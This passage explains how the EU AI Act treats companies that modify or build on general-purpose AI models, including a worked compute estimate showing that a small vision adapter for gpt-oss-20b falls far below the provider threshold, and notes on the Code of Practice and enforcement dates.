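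The Commission intended this result. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold normally has to provide the documentation, data summary and copyright policy only for the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

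When a company uses another developer's model in a product for the EU market, the original developer normally remains the model's provider. If the developer has explicitly excluded EU use, as Meta did with Llama 3.2 Vision, the company using the model becomes the provider instead. An American company that offered Europeans an app based on Llama 3.2 Vision could therefore become a provider without changing the model. It probably would not become one if it built the app by attaching its own small vision adapter to the text-only Llama 3.

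The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, covers changes to models that pose systemic risk. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their risk report when there is reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed the model's abilities. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined.

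### The calculation for a small vision adapter

The $20 vision version of gpt-oss-20b shows how far a typical retrofit is from the threshold. Its developer used about 7 hours of computing time on an A100, including all the failed attempts. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to count training operations, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. The hardware method is simpler here. An A100 performs at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the upper limit is

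7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 operations.

If the developer cannot estimate how much computing power OpenAI used, the threshold is a fixed figure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives this as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Even the lower figure, 3.3 × 10^22 operations, is about 4,200 times what the adapter used.

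To reach the one-third threshold, the developer would need nearly 30,000 hours on an A100 running at full speed. At the project's price of about $2.90 an hour, that would cost around $85,000, and at least twice as much at realistic speeds. The developer is therefore not a provider under this test and does not have to assess what the new ability adds. Other parts of the AI Act could still apply to a product that uses the model.

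### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, a year later. Until then, its AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about how to comply. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expected these discussions to intensify after August 2026, and it expected to use its formal powers when they were not enough.

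The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems (Mayer Brown, 2026). Those rules are separate from the duties for general-purpose models.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to many of the models that outsiders extended, such as Gemma 3 and the first Magistral, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.
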